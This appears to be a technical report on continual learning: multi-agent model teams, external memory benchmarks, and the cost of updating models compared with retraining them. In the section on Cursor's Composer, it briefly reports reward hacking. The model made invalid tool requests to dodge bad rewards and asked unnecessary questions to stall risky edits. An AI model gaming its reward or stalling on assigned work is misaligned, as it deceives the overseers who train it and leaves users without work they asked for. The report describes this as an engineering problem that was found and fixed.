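More computation helps most when the team's members have done little reasoning themselves. In one set of experiments, the researchers set the models' reasoning to a minimum and limited each answer to 4,096 tokens. GPT-5 scored 46.7 on a mathematics contest and the Conductor's team scored 66.7. With the limits raised to their maximum, GPT-5 scored 90.8 and the team scored 93.3. The gap shrank from 20 points to 2.5, partly because there was less room to improve, but probably also because GPT-5 could now do some of the team's work itself.

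Checking is harder to measure. In one of Sakana's examples, GPT-5.5 set up a server for software packages and got a reply when it tested the connection. Opus 4.8 then found that the reply had come from an old server that was still running, and GPT-5.5 used this to fix its work. In another example, Opus looked for the cause of a login bug on the server but didn't find it. GPT-5.5 then started afresh and found the cause in the user's program.

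A checker helps more if it tends to make different mistakes from the model it checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 70% of tasks right and corrects every mistake the checker finds. A checker that catches 60% of the mistakes raises the total to 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 88%. A copy of the same model that catches only 20% raises it to 76%. If the better checker also wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct answers, and the model then replaces them with wrong ones, the total falls from 88% to 81%.

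No experiment in these papers measures this gain separately. Xu and colleagues removed either the thinker or all three roles, but never just the verifier, and Sakana chose the examples from Fugu.

### One model with the same budget

It is fairer to compare the team with a single model that uses as much computation. In a rough version of this comparison, TRINITY solved 61.5% of programming problems, using about 2,000 output tokens on each. Nielsen and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 57.6% with almost the same number of tokens when it revised its own answer up to five times. However, different models can use different amounts of computation to produce the same number of tokens, and GPT-5's reasoning was again set to its minimum.

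The result can reverse when models are allowed to reason. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with several kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. Given the same number of reasoning tokens as the teams, the single agents consistently matched or beat them.

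The paper's explanation rests on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory:

I(answer; message) ≤ I(answer; evidence)

Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. If one agent reads ten pages of evidence and passes on a three-line message, the message can't reveal more about the correct answer than the ten pages do, and it may leave out the decisive detail. An agent working alone still has all ten pages in its context.

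This is a strong objection to splitting work among copies of one model. It is weaker against a team of different models, because the inequality assumes that the second agent learns about the question only from the first agent's message. A different model also brings knowledge from its own training, and an orchestrator can let it read the original question.

Coordination also uses part of the budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a team about tripled its turns. One kind of team took 44.3 turns on average, 6.2 times as many as a single agent. With the same total budget, each turn has to be much shorter.

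The study also fitted a formula to predict performance from the models' ability, the type of task and the way the agents coordinated. It explained only 37% of the variation in results left out of the fitting, so there is no simple rule yet for when a team is worth using.

Two systems with the same average token budget can still use different amounts on individual tasks. One might use 4,800 tokens on every task, while the other uses 1,000 on easy tasks and 8,600 on hard ones. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) sets out a stricter method, in which each attempt has a fixed limit that covers every agent's output, including hidden reasoning and messages to other agents. If the team uses up its tokens on coordination, the attempt ends. Sakana hasn't published such a comparison for Fugu Ultra, so it isn't clear how much of its lead would remain.

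### Updating by substitution

Fugu's members are all general models, or at least started that way. GPT-5.5 may be better at mathematics and Opus 4.8 at finding bugs, but either can attempt almost any of the tasks in the table, and their developers keep producing better versions. Fugu's success therefore doesn't show that combining narrow specialists would produce general ability, or that developers could stop retraining general models.

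Fugu Ultra does show that a team can improve without its owner retraining the members. For version 1.1, Sakana brought newer models into the pool. Scores rose by up to 7.9 points at the same price, according to Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*. The announcement also says the new version beat Fable 5, which was still not in the pool, at complex programming and reasoning.

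Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* says that version 2.0 relies on a swappable pool of "open and specialized models". Version 2.0 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight tests, one of them Sakana's own. This suggests that a team of models doesn't need to include the strongest proprietary ones, but it still needs other developers to keep releasing good models.

Replacing a member updates the team without the team learning from experience. Like a retrained successor, a new member would know nothing about a customer's earlier corrections unless someone had written them down. Those corrections wouldn't have changed the old member's weights either, so the team remains a set of fixed models even if its membership changes every few months.

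Replacing a model also takes some training, because the orchestrator has to learn what the new one can do. The Decoder reports that Sakana needs about two weeks of training and evaluation to add a leading model. Nielsen and colleagues trained a Conductor to work with random selections from its pool, so that customers could exclude some models. But the Conductor had used all of those models in training, and choosing among familiar models is easier than judging a new one.

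The orchestrator is probably the easiest part of such a team to update continually. TRINITY's orchestrator has fewer than 20,000 trainable numbers, and training it requires only knowing whether the team succeeded, which a company could often learn from its users. The orchestrator could then keep improving at choosing models for that company's work, but better choices alone wouldn't teach the models to do a task that none of them could already do.

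## Whether memory outside the weights is enough

A model with fixed weights can improve at a job if software gives it records of its earlier work. Dario Amodei thinks putting such records in the context window may be enough for most jobs. Researchers have begun to test how much models gain from these records.

### Four ways to give a fixed model experience

The simplest method is to keep the full history by putting every earlier task, action and result back into the context window. No detail is lost until the window fills, but the model must process the whole history again for each task. If each task leaves a record of 2,000 tokens, the model processes about 2 million tokens of history before its 1,000th task, and about a billion over all 1,000. Providers charge less for text that a model has processed recently, but the total cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks.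 Dorovatas and colleagues add that models reason less well as their context gets longer.

A model with a notepad writes short notes as it works and reads them before the next step. Reading the notes takes little compute, but the model has to choose what to keep for the next task before it receives that task.

A retrieval system stores many entries and shows the model only those that seem relevant. Mem0, for example, extracts facts from each step and later looks up the ones closest in meaning to the current task. If the software retrieved five 2,000-token records per task, the model would read only 10 million tokens of history over 1,000 tasks. However, the search may miss an entry that the task requires.

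A playbook holds general advice instead of records. A system called ACE adds, edits or removes a few entries after each task, because rewriting the whole playbook every time tends to lose useful details. These updates take extra calls to the model, and the advice can be too general. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that correctly sorts some numbers from largest to smallest and writes the rule "put larger numbers first". The next task requires the opposite order, so the rule leads to a wrong answer.

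Some kind of memory usually helps. *SCLATE* (2026) compares ten combinations of agent software and memory across ten models and 346 rounds of work. Every memory setup did better than no memory, but adding a separate memory system to an agent that already kept its own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

### Continual Learning Bench

A high score doesn't show that a system has learned anything, because a strong model may do well from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh every time. The system's gain is the difference:

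gain = reward with experience − reward without experience

The benchmark, released in June 2026, has 301 problems in six domains. Experts in each domain checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

| Domain | Problems | What experience can teach | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | The project, after nine bugs |
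| Signal processing | 90 radio scans | Which transmitters exist, even when silent | More transmitters become visible |
| Epidemiology | 20 sets of survival estimates for a fictional disease | How patients' traits affect survival | Five studies record different traits |
| Databases | 40 questions | How the database stores its data | A migration after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed habits | The opponent, four times |
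| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | Growth rates by product and city | The shop whose sales are visible |

In the database task, the system answers questions about Amazon product reviews and can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. The designers gave the columns obscure names, such as "prc" for price, and stored electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. A system that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries.

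After question 20, the designers migrate the database. They add a new column of electronics prices, "prc_v2", but leave the old one in place. They also split the dates of musical instrument reviews into years and months, erase 30% of the original dates and replace one table with a new version. The system then has to work out which parts of what it has learned are now wrong.

To compare different tasks, the researchers divide the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

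normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

Suppose a system always answers correctly, using six exploratory queries per question without experience and three with it. Its reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8, which is 50% of the available gain (0.2 / 0.4).

The best real system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, captured 25.4%, and the same model with a notepad captured 18.2%. ACE captured 8.6% at the highest cost of any system, but the researchers tested it only with GPT-5.4, so it is fairer to compare it with other GPT-5.4 results.

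| Model and memory | Gain, June 2026 | Gain, late November 2026 | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than ACE, and better than the notepads used with Sonnet and GPT-5.4. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with a notepad (9.4%) than with its full history (6.2%), and Mem0 matched the full history's gain in June and was slightly ahead by November. The notepad's effect also depended on the task. In sales forecasting, it gave Sonnet the largest gain of any system, but in poker Sonnet won 115 big blinds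 (a unit of betting) with its notes and 317 without any experience.

The November figures come from the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which listed the same 12 systems. The scores on radio scans hadn't changed, so the new totals probably reflect a different way of combining the task scores, not new runs.

Xiao and colleagues tested newer models in October. With their full history, Claude Opus 4.8 captured 19.1% of the available gain (compared with 19.5% for Opus 4.7), GPT-5.5 captured 29.9% (20.1% for GPT-5.4) and Gemini 3.7 Flash captured 23.4% (16.4% for Gemini 3 Flash). The GPT and Gemini models therefore seem to have improved, although Xiao and colleagues also let the newer models reason for longer. ACE still did badly, with gains between 3.6% and 8.8%.

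These percentages make the systems look worse than they are. In the database task, full marks require answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, which nobody could do on the first question. There are no human scores yet to show what a good learner could achieve. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that changes its weights, so the low gains don't show that changing the weights would work better.

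The benchmark's fairly short sequences may also favour full history. In the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), Asawa acknowledged that longer ones might expose the method's limits. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) makes the same objection, arguing that the history that stores useful knowledge also keeps increasing the cost.

Some scores may also reflect flaws in the first release. Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *Routed Continual Learning* that agents doing the software task could look up later bug fixes in each project's history. In sales forecasting, agents could save files from one year to the next, so even a system that was supposed to rely on its context could also use saved files as memory.

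### Why early mistakes persist

Asawa and colleagues often saw systems stick to early, incorrect conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Xiao and colleagues traced one such case in the database task. Early on, the agent's notes recorded that the right price came from the column "prc". After the migration, the software retrieved this note for a question whose answer was in "prc_v2". The agent checked only the old column and got the answer wrong.

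The mistake was easy to make because the old column still existed, so the query returned a plausible price instead of an error. Nothing in the note indicated that it described the database before the migration, either. Most memory systems would then add a new note about the failure and leave the old one unchanged. The software selects notes by similarity to the question, so it could easily retrieve the misleading one again.

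Xiao and colleagues' system, ReHarness, corrects old notes. After each task, the model compares every note it used with the experience that produced it and with the latest result. In this case, the model replaced the rule about "prc" with advice to list all the columns that might contain prices. Two questions later, the agent checked both columns and found the right answer in two queries.

With Claude Opus 4.8, these corrections raised the gain on Continual Learning Bench from 14.4% to 21.7%, slightly above the 19.1% for full history. ReHarness cost about $254 per run, while full history cost $314. Retrieving the five most relevant records cost $85 and produced a gain of 16.5%. So part of the problem comes from how systems maintain their notes, and developers can fix that part without changing the weights.

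Corrections helped little in poker, where a good decision can lose because of the cards. In sales forecasting, the feedback didn't show which predictions were wrong or in which direction. One agent received a single score for 75 predictions and decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, so it lowered its forecast to about 230 a year for five years. The next score was slightly lower, so the agent decided it had underestimated sales and predicted growth from 321 to 580, although it could have chosen something in between.

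In the epidemiology task, an agent didn't apply useful evidence it already had. By the 15th set of estimates, it had seen earlier studies that measured traits missing from the current one. But it decided that patient groups defined by those traits came from an unrelated study, and submitted the same three survival estimates for 28 of the 36 groups. A larger memory store wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

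### Keeping unrelated experience apart

Continual Learning Bench tests each system on one kind of work at a time, but a real assistant might fix a bug, answer a customer and then return to the bug. Philip and colleagues shuffled the six sequences together with 97 customer-service conversations from a bank, keeping the original order within each. They tested four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

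With one shared history, the models captured on average 1.5% of the available gain, and Opus 5 did slightly worse than with no history. Adding a router, which assigned each problem to an existing history or a new one, raised the average to 22.2%. When the router could also choose among five kinds of memory, such as full history for databases and a statistical model for sales, the average reached 28.0%. This version cost 65–72% less than the shared history.

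Part of the improvement may come from extra room, since the shared history could hold 100,000 tokens and each separate history could hold that many too. Even so, another test, on code repair, suggests that unrelated experience does interfere. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same stored lessons in two arrangements. Average performance was 0.713 when the agent could use all the lessons for any task, and 0.816 when it could use only those from the same family of tasks.

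These systems keep a separate memory for each job but use a single general model for all of them. Learning one job therefore doesn't disturb another, which is one of the benefits claimed for specialised models.

Memory also helps only if earlier tasks contain something that later ones can use. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested memory systems on coding, online research and reasoning tasks. They designed some task sequences so that the agent could reuse partial solutions, evidence or ways of working, and compared these with ordinary sequences that didn't guarantee any overlap. The designed sequences showed clear differences in how well the memory systems learned. On the ordinary sequences, the systems were harder to tell apart, gains were often small and memory sometimes made performance worse.

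AgentCL therefore supports Asawa and colleagues' decision to build tasks around a shared structure instead of using a series of unrelated questions. It also makes it harder to predict how much memory would help in a real job, because that depends on how repetitive the job is. Like Continual Learning Bench, it tests only memory outside the weights.

### Prompts and compressed context compared with weight changes

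*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods, two of which, ACE and GEPA, change only the prompt. GEPA has a language model reflect on mistakes and suggest new prompts, then keeps the ones that score best. Using GEPA on financial questions raised the model's performance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared when the method moved on to biology. ACE was only slightly more stable. Forgetting can therefore also occur in text outside the weights. But a developer could have saved the financial prompt and reused it for financial questions, so the loss comes from using a single prompt for every subject.

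Of all the methods, including those that retrained the whole model, the prompt method GEPA was best at learning Wikipedia facts that had changed. It scored 0.24 on these facts in the last month, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. In the share-price test, neither prompt method learned anything from past annual reports that helped with later years.

Two other methods compress context. Cartridges trains a small component to stand in for a long text, so the model doesn't have to read it again. In-place test-time training adjusts some weights while the model processes an input and then resets them. Both did relatively little damage to old knowledge but added little new knowledge. On changed facts, Cartridges averaged 0.8 points below the original model. In-place test-time training could accumulate almost no experience here, because each reset erased what it had learned.

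Prompts did better when the agent had to carry out a series of actions in an email program. A playbook raised the success rate of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step tasks. The retrained model reached 40%, but it had only 8 billion weights, so these figures don't show which approach is better.

Text generally works well for specific facts and procedures until something overwrites it or it becomes outdated. Only self-distillation kept all three unrelated skills. The tests used fairly small models, and a stronger model might write better prompts for itself.

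### Memory that learns during use

Some researchers are trying to combine the speed of context with the compactness of weights. In test-time training, part of the network keeps learning while the model is in use. In Titans, which Ali Behrouz and other Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, this part is a small memory network.

For each piece of text, the model produces a key, k, which represents what to look up, and a value, v, which represents what to remember. The memory then adjusts its own weights to predict the value from the key:

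error = (M(k) − v)²

change = η × previous change − θ × slope of the error

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + change

Surprising text produces a large error, which changes the memory more. The model computes three numbers for each input: θ controls how strongly the memory responds to the error, η controls how far earlier surprises carry over, and α controls how quickly old memories fade.

Suppose the memory is a single weight, m, which starts at 0, and its prediction for key k is m × k. A home robot is told that the hall fern (key 1) needs water every 7 days. Let η be 0.5, θ 0.25 and α 0.1. The slope is 2 × (0 − 7) = −14, so the change is 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 and m becomes 3.5. If the owner repeats the instruction, the slope is −7 and the change is 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.5. The weight is now 0.9 × 3.5 + 3.5 = 6.65, which is close to 7.

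But if a cactus has a similar key of 0.8, the memory predicts 0.8 × 6.65, or about 5 days, though the cactus may need water only once a month. A real memory network has far more weights, so it can keep more items apart. Still, Dorovatas and colleagues point out that items stored in shared weights interfere with one another. They argue that such a memory can simply move catastrophic forgetting from the main model to another part of the system.

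In 2025, Behrouz and colleagues extended the idea with Nested Learning, which lets different parts of a network change at different speeds. Fast parts can adapt to the current text, while slow parts keep information that stays useful for longer. The researchers trained a model built this way, HOPE, in versions with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. These did slightly better on standard language tests than Titans and other designs of similar size.

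These experiments don't show whether the approach works in models hundreds of times larger, or whether a memory network can absorb months of work without losing what it learned at the start. Continual Learning Bench doesn't include Titans or HOPE, so their gains can't be compared with those from notes or full history.

### A core model with two kinds of memory

At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Dorovatas and 23 co-authors argued that a system should use both context and changes to its weights. In their design, a core model holds general knowledge and skills, working memory holds what the model needs for the current task, and long-term memory keeps facts and experiences for later. The system uses new experience immediately through its context and only occasionally trains the core model on what it has collected.

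The design borrows from a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus quickly records individual events, while the cortex slowly learns general patterns from many of them. During sleep, the hippocampus replays some of these events, which helps the cortex learn from them without overwriting what it has already learned. In the proposed system, long-term memory acts as the hippocampus and the core model as the cortex.

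Suppose the home robot notices that the hall fern is turning brown:

1. The robot's observations enter working memory, along with the owner's remark that the fern used to be in the bathroom. The core model suggests that the radiator may be drying it out, and the robot moves it.
2. The fern recovers. The robot stores the symptoms, the move and the result in long-term memory.
3. A month later, a palm near another radiator starts to turn brown. The system retrieves the fern's case into working memory, and the robot moves the palm at once. Its weights still haven't changed.
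4. After many such cases, the system enters a quiet period in which it replays them and trains the core model to recognise plants suffering from dry heat.
5. The system compresses or deletes old records that it no longer needs. It keeps the fact that the fern is now in the bathroom, because that describes one house and could change tomorrow.

If this worked, the robot would use each lesson immediately and eventually learn a general skill that it could apply without looking anything up.

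Researchers have shown that some of the parts work separately. Models benefit from retrieved records, and the self-distillation experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues moved information from a model's context into its weights. Fast-Slow Training comes closer to the whole design because it changes the prompt quickly and the weights slowly, but it learns from tasks that researchers have chosen. Dorovatas and colleagues present a framework without experiments. Nobody has yet shown the full cycle working over a long period.

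The system would first have to decide what to store, which is difficult because an observation may turn out to matter only months later, as the move from the bathroom did. It would also have to decide when to train the core model and which memories to use. Dorovatas and colleagues leave open whether developers should write these rules or the system should learn them. A false conclusion that reached the weights would probably be harder to remove than one in a notepad, so the system would need to catch mistakes like the one about "prc" before training on them.

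It is also unclear whether rare training would prevent forgetting. Dorovatas and colleagues expect it to reduce the risk naturally, but the approximate damage to old abilities, ½ ΔwᵀHΔw, depends on the total change in the weights. Ten equal updates in the same direction do 100 times the damage of one, and so does a single update ten times as large. Waiting helps because it lets the system train on many experiences together, mix in old material and test the result before using it.

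Updating the core model could also make some of its memories unusable. Plain text would still be readable, but systems can also store memories as internal representations, which are more compact but tied to a particular model. Dorovatas and colleagues note that other models can't directly read many of these. A retrained version of the same model might misread them too, in which case the system would have to convert them after each update.

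The modules in this proposal are different kinds of memory, not specialists in different subjects. If the proposal succeeded, it would support the view that weights must keep changing after release, but it would need only one general model.

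## Whether piecemeal updating is cheaper than retraining

A single update needs far less computing power than a full training run, but frequent updates can use up much of that saving. A company may also spend more on experiments, post-training and running its models than on the training runs that updating replaces.

### The cost of an update

Training a language model takes roughly

operations = 6 × active weights × tokens

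For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition with every active weight to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens. The training run takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer then updates the model on 200 billion tokens of new text, mixed with enough old text to make up a quarter of the total. The update uses about 267 billion tokens and takes 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or 1.3% of the original run.

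A year of weekly updates would take about 70% as much compute as the original training run. But by then, 10.4 trillion tokens of new text would have accumulated, and training a new model on all the old and new text would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The updates would take 46% of that and keep the model current all year.

Post-training could reverse the result. If the developer had to repeat it after every weekly update, at a tenth of the cost of the original run, it would add the cost of 5.2 full runs a year. Safety tests would add more. Updating the post-trained model directly would avoid repeating post-training, but might damage the behaviour it learned there.

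Preparing the new text also takes computing power. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to pick the most useful medical text for a model with 1.1 billion weights. Training on 1 billion selected tokens worked better than training on 10 billion tokens with ordinary replay, but it cut chip time by a factor of only 3.9 because the selection software also had to process the many documents it rejected. In the standard version, which uses 4 billion tokens, preparation took about 40% of the total chip time.

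### Training runs and research budgets

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × fraction used × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimate assumes a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If training runs at a quarter of that speed and a chip costs $2 an hour, the illustrative full run costs about $27 million and each update about $360,000. Across the estimate's range of assumptions, the full run costs between $14 million and $67 million.

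Developing a leading system costs much more than its final training run, partly because developers run many experiments first. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs, including post-training, accounted for only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, with wide margins of error.

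Even a large saving on final training runs might barely affect the research budget. If OpenAI had cut the cost of its final runs by 30%, it would have saved about 3% of its spending on research computing. It would also have needed new experiments to find out how to update its models well.

A company that starts from someone else's model can save much more. When Cursor built Composer on Kimi K2.5, it didn't have to pay for Kimi's training run or the experiments behind it, because someone else had already paid for both.

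### How well updated models match retrained ones

The early evidence was encouraging. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* compares two versions of a model with 10 billion weights. The researchers trained one on 300 billion tokens and then on 300 billion from a newer collection, with 5% replay. They trained the other from scratch on both collections together. The average prediction error was 1.89 for the updated model and 1.87 for the retrained one, and their average test scores were 47.7 and 48.0. If a model trained on the first collection already existed, updating it took half as much computation as retraining.

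Despite those averages, the updated model did much worse on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores about 25. It scored 28.8, while the retrained model scored 37.8. The researchers suspect that they used too little training data, and point out that another group later used their techniques without losing performance on MMLU.

The best way to update a model also seems to depend on the size of the update. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, towards the end of pretraining. In the experiments with 300-billion-token updates, raising it again helped the model learn new material but also caused some forgetting, even when the "new" material was the same as the old. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024), however, reports that when a model already trained on 8 trillion tokens was trained on another 300 billion, any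 increase in the learning rate made it less accurate.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested a much longer series of updates. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on web pages collected in May 2013, then updated it with each of 113 later collections, up to July 2024. In the best version, old pages made up half of each update, and the learning rate fell gradually over the series. The whole process used 440 billion tokens. The researchers also trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of the period, which took 1.16 trillion tokens and 2.6 times as much computation.

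The updated model predicted web text about as well as the retrained series, but it had the advantage of more recent text, since a retrained model could be up to two years out of date before its successor arrived. When both models had seen the same amount of text up to the same date, the retrained one did better.

The results also varied by subject. The table shows how much worse each approach predicted text from around the date of its latest training data, compared with a model trained from scratch on all the months.

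| Material | Updates without replay | Updates with half replay | Retraining every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
| Answers to maths questions | 0.008 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.008 |

Replay helped with the programming library NumPy, which dates from 1995, because the older web pages contained more about it. It made the model worse at PyTorch, a library from 2016, probably because much of the replayed text came from before PyTorch existed. A developer who uses the same proportion of replay for every subject will therefore keep too much old material in some and too little in others.

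In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six existing models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used 6 billion tokens of educational web pages newer than each model's original training data, which was at most 0.3% of the amount used in its original pretraining. Five of the six got better at answering questions about both newer and older news. Average performance on 13 general tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

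Some of the old knowledge survived because the new web data naturally repeated a lot of old material. Roughly 60–70% of the pages came from addresses that the web crawler had visited before. A company training a model on its own private records wouldn't get this benefit.

However, the models forgot individual facts. Across all the settings, they lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. For instance, OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% of true-or-false questions about recent events, and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Some of these changes were probably due to guessing, which Harmon and colleagues corrected for in their study of forgetting but Öncel and colleagues did not.

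Models that had trained longer generally learned less. Gemma 3 1B, pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens, improved its score on recent events by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained on up to 9 trillion tokens, got slightly worse. The models differ in other ways, but the result fits the evidence that long training reduces a network's ability to learn.

The researchers then put two of the updated models through post-training. The models kept the new knowledge when they were trained to follow instructions. Training on people's preferences between answers improved OLMo 2 7B's knowledge further but erased some of Llama 3.1 8B's gains. Öncel and colleagues recommend updating a model before post-training, so a developer who follows their method has to repeat post-training after every update. They didn't train any models from scratch, so their results don't show how much full retraining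 would have added.

### Why developers start again

An update can give a model new knowledge, but it normally leaves the network's size and design unchanged. A developer who wants to rearrange the layers or divide text into tokens differently usually can't reuse all the old weights. The old design also largely determines what the model costs to run. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives running performance as one of the Cursor team's reasons for choosing Kimi K2.5.

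Old data can also hold a model back. Li and colleagues' first model, trained only on pages from May 2013, scored 48.5 on a set of general tests. After further training on all the later months mixed together, it scored 49.9, while a model trained from scratch scored 50.6. The later data wasn't added month by month, so the starting point itself may explain the gap. The difference is small, but it suggests that a developer who has collected better data may get a better model by starting again.

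As budgets grow, reusing an old model also saves a smaller share of the next one's cost. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. This covers more than training, but if a company's spending on final training runs tripled every year, reusing last year's model would save at most a third of the cost of the next one, and might require the company to keep an old design.

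Loss of plasticity may be a less urgent reason to retrain. A model with 100 billion weights would begin to decline after about 81 trillion tokens, according to the formula from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues. The illustrative model, updated weekly, would take more than four years to reach that point, and its developer would probably have replaced it by then. The formula comes from much smaller models, so this is only a rough guide.

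Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announces that the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* adds that the new model is about the size of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models, and that Cursor also wants it to do work other than coding. Continued training had been a good way to specialise a general model, but Cursor chose a new training run when it wanted a larger model with broader abilities.

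### How Cursor updates its products

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company quickly learns which suggestions people want.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turn these reactions into rewards. In a simplified version, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

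0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

The expected reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model should therefore make the suggestion at a 40% chance, where the expected reward is 0.15, but not at 20%, where it is −0.05.

This kind of reinforcement learning works best with reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to keep releasing new versions to collect suitable data, and each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of programming, they therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main gain was fewer bad suggestions.

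Cursor's Composer model does longer tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes each five-hour update. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious declines in performance before releasing it.

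Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the updates, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% sooner. These improvements are modest, but Cursor measured them in real work rather than on a benchmark.

Continual updates also created work for Cursor's engineers. The company originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad reward. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. The engineers found both problems and changed the rewards. A company that updates its model every few hours has to keep paying people to watch for behaviour like this.

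These results also do not show that Composer could improve indefinitely. For Composer 2.5, Cursor went back to the original Kimi K2.5 checkpoint instead of continuing to update the same weights.

### Learning from one user

Javed accepts that Tab and Composer are examples of continual learning, but he thinks their method is inefficient and unsuitable for most purposes. In the interview with Sequoia, he objected that Cursor has to combine data from many users before each update. Updating a whole model on one person's latest example with ordinary training could badly damage what the model already knew. A large batch reduces this risk because the peculiarities of individual examples partly cancel out.

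Training a shared model on many users' examples at once may fail to teach it one person's preferences. Suppose one programmer in a batch of 1,000 wants every date written in an unusual format and everyone else uses the standard one. That programmer's example makes up only 0.1% of the batch, and the rest train the model to use the standard format. The shared model will probably keep using that format, which suits most users but not the programmer who wanted the change.

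Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) contrasts a model that summarises documents, which can learn from thousands of examples, with an employee, who may hear an instruction once and have to remember it for years. Pooled updates suit the first kind of learning much better. A written note is cheaper for the second and may be enough.

Jackson and colleagues want to adapt Composer to particular organisations, a compromise between one shared model and a model for each person. A large company might produce enough data for useful batches, but a small firm or a single household probably wouldn't.

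### The cost of serving personal weights

Even if an algorithm could learn safely from one person, giving every user a separate full model would be expensive. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. When several users share the same weights, the chip can read them once and produce a token for each user, but if every user has different weights, it has to read each set separately.

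Suppose 64 people are using a model with 100 billion weights, all of them active, and each weight takes up one byte. If they share one model, the chips store 100 gigabytes and read them once to produce 64 tokens, one for each person. If each person has a personal model, the chips store and read 6,400 gigabytes for the same output. The arithmetic for each token is the same, but the chips spend much more time fetching weights.

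Adapters avoid most of this overhead. A rank-16 adapter with about 0.4% as many weights as the model would take up 0.4 gigabytes, so the shared model and 64 adapters would need about 126 gigabytes. The chips could still process the shared part for everyone together and then add each person's small correction.

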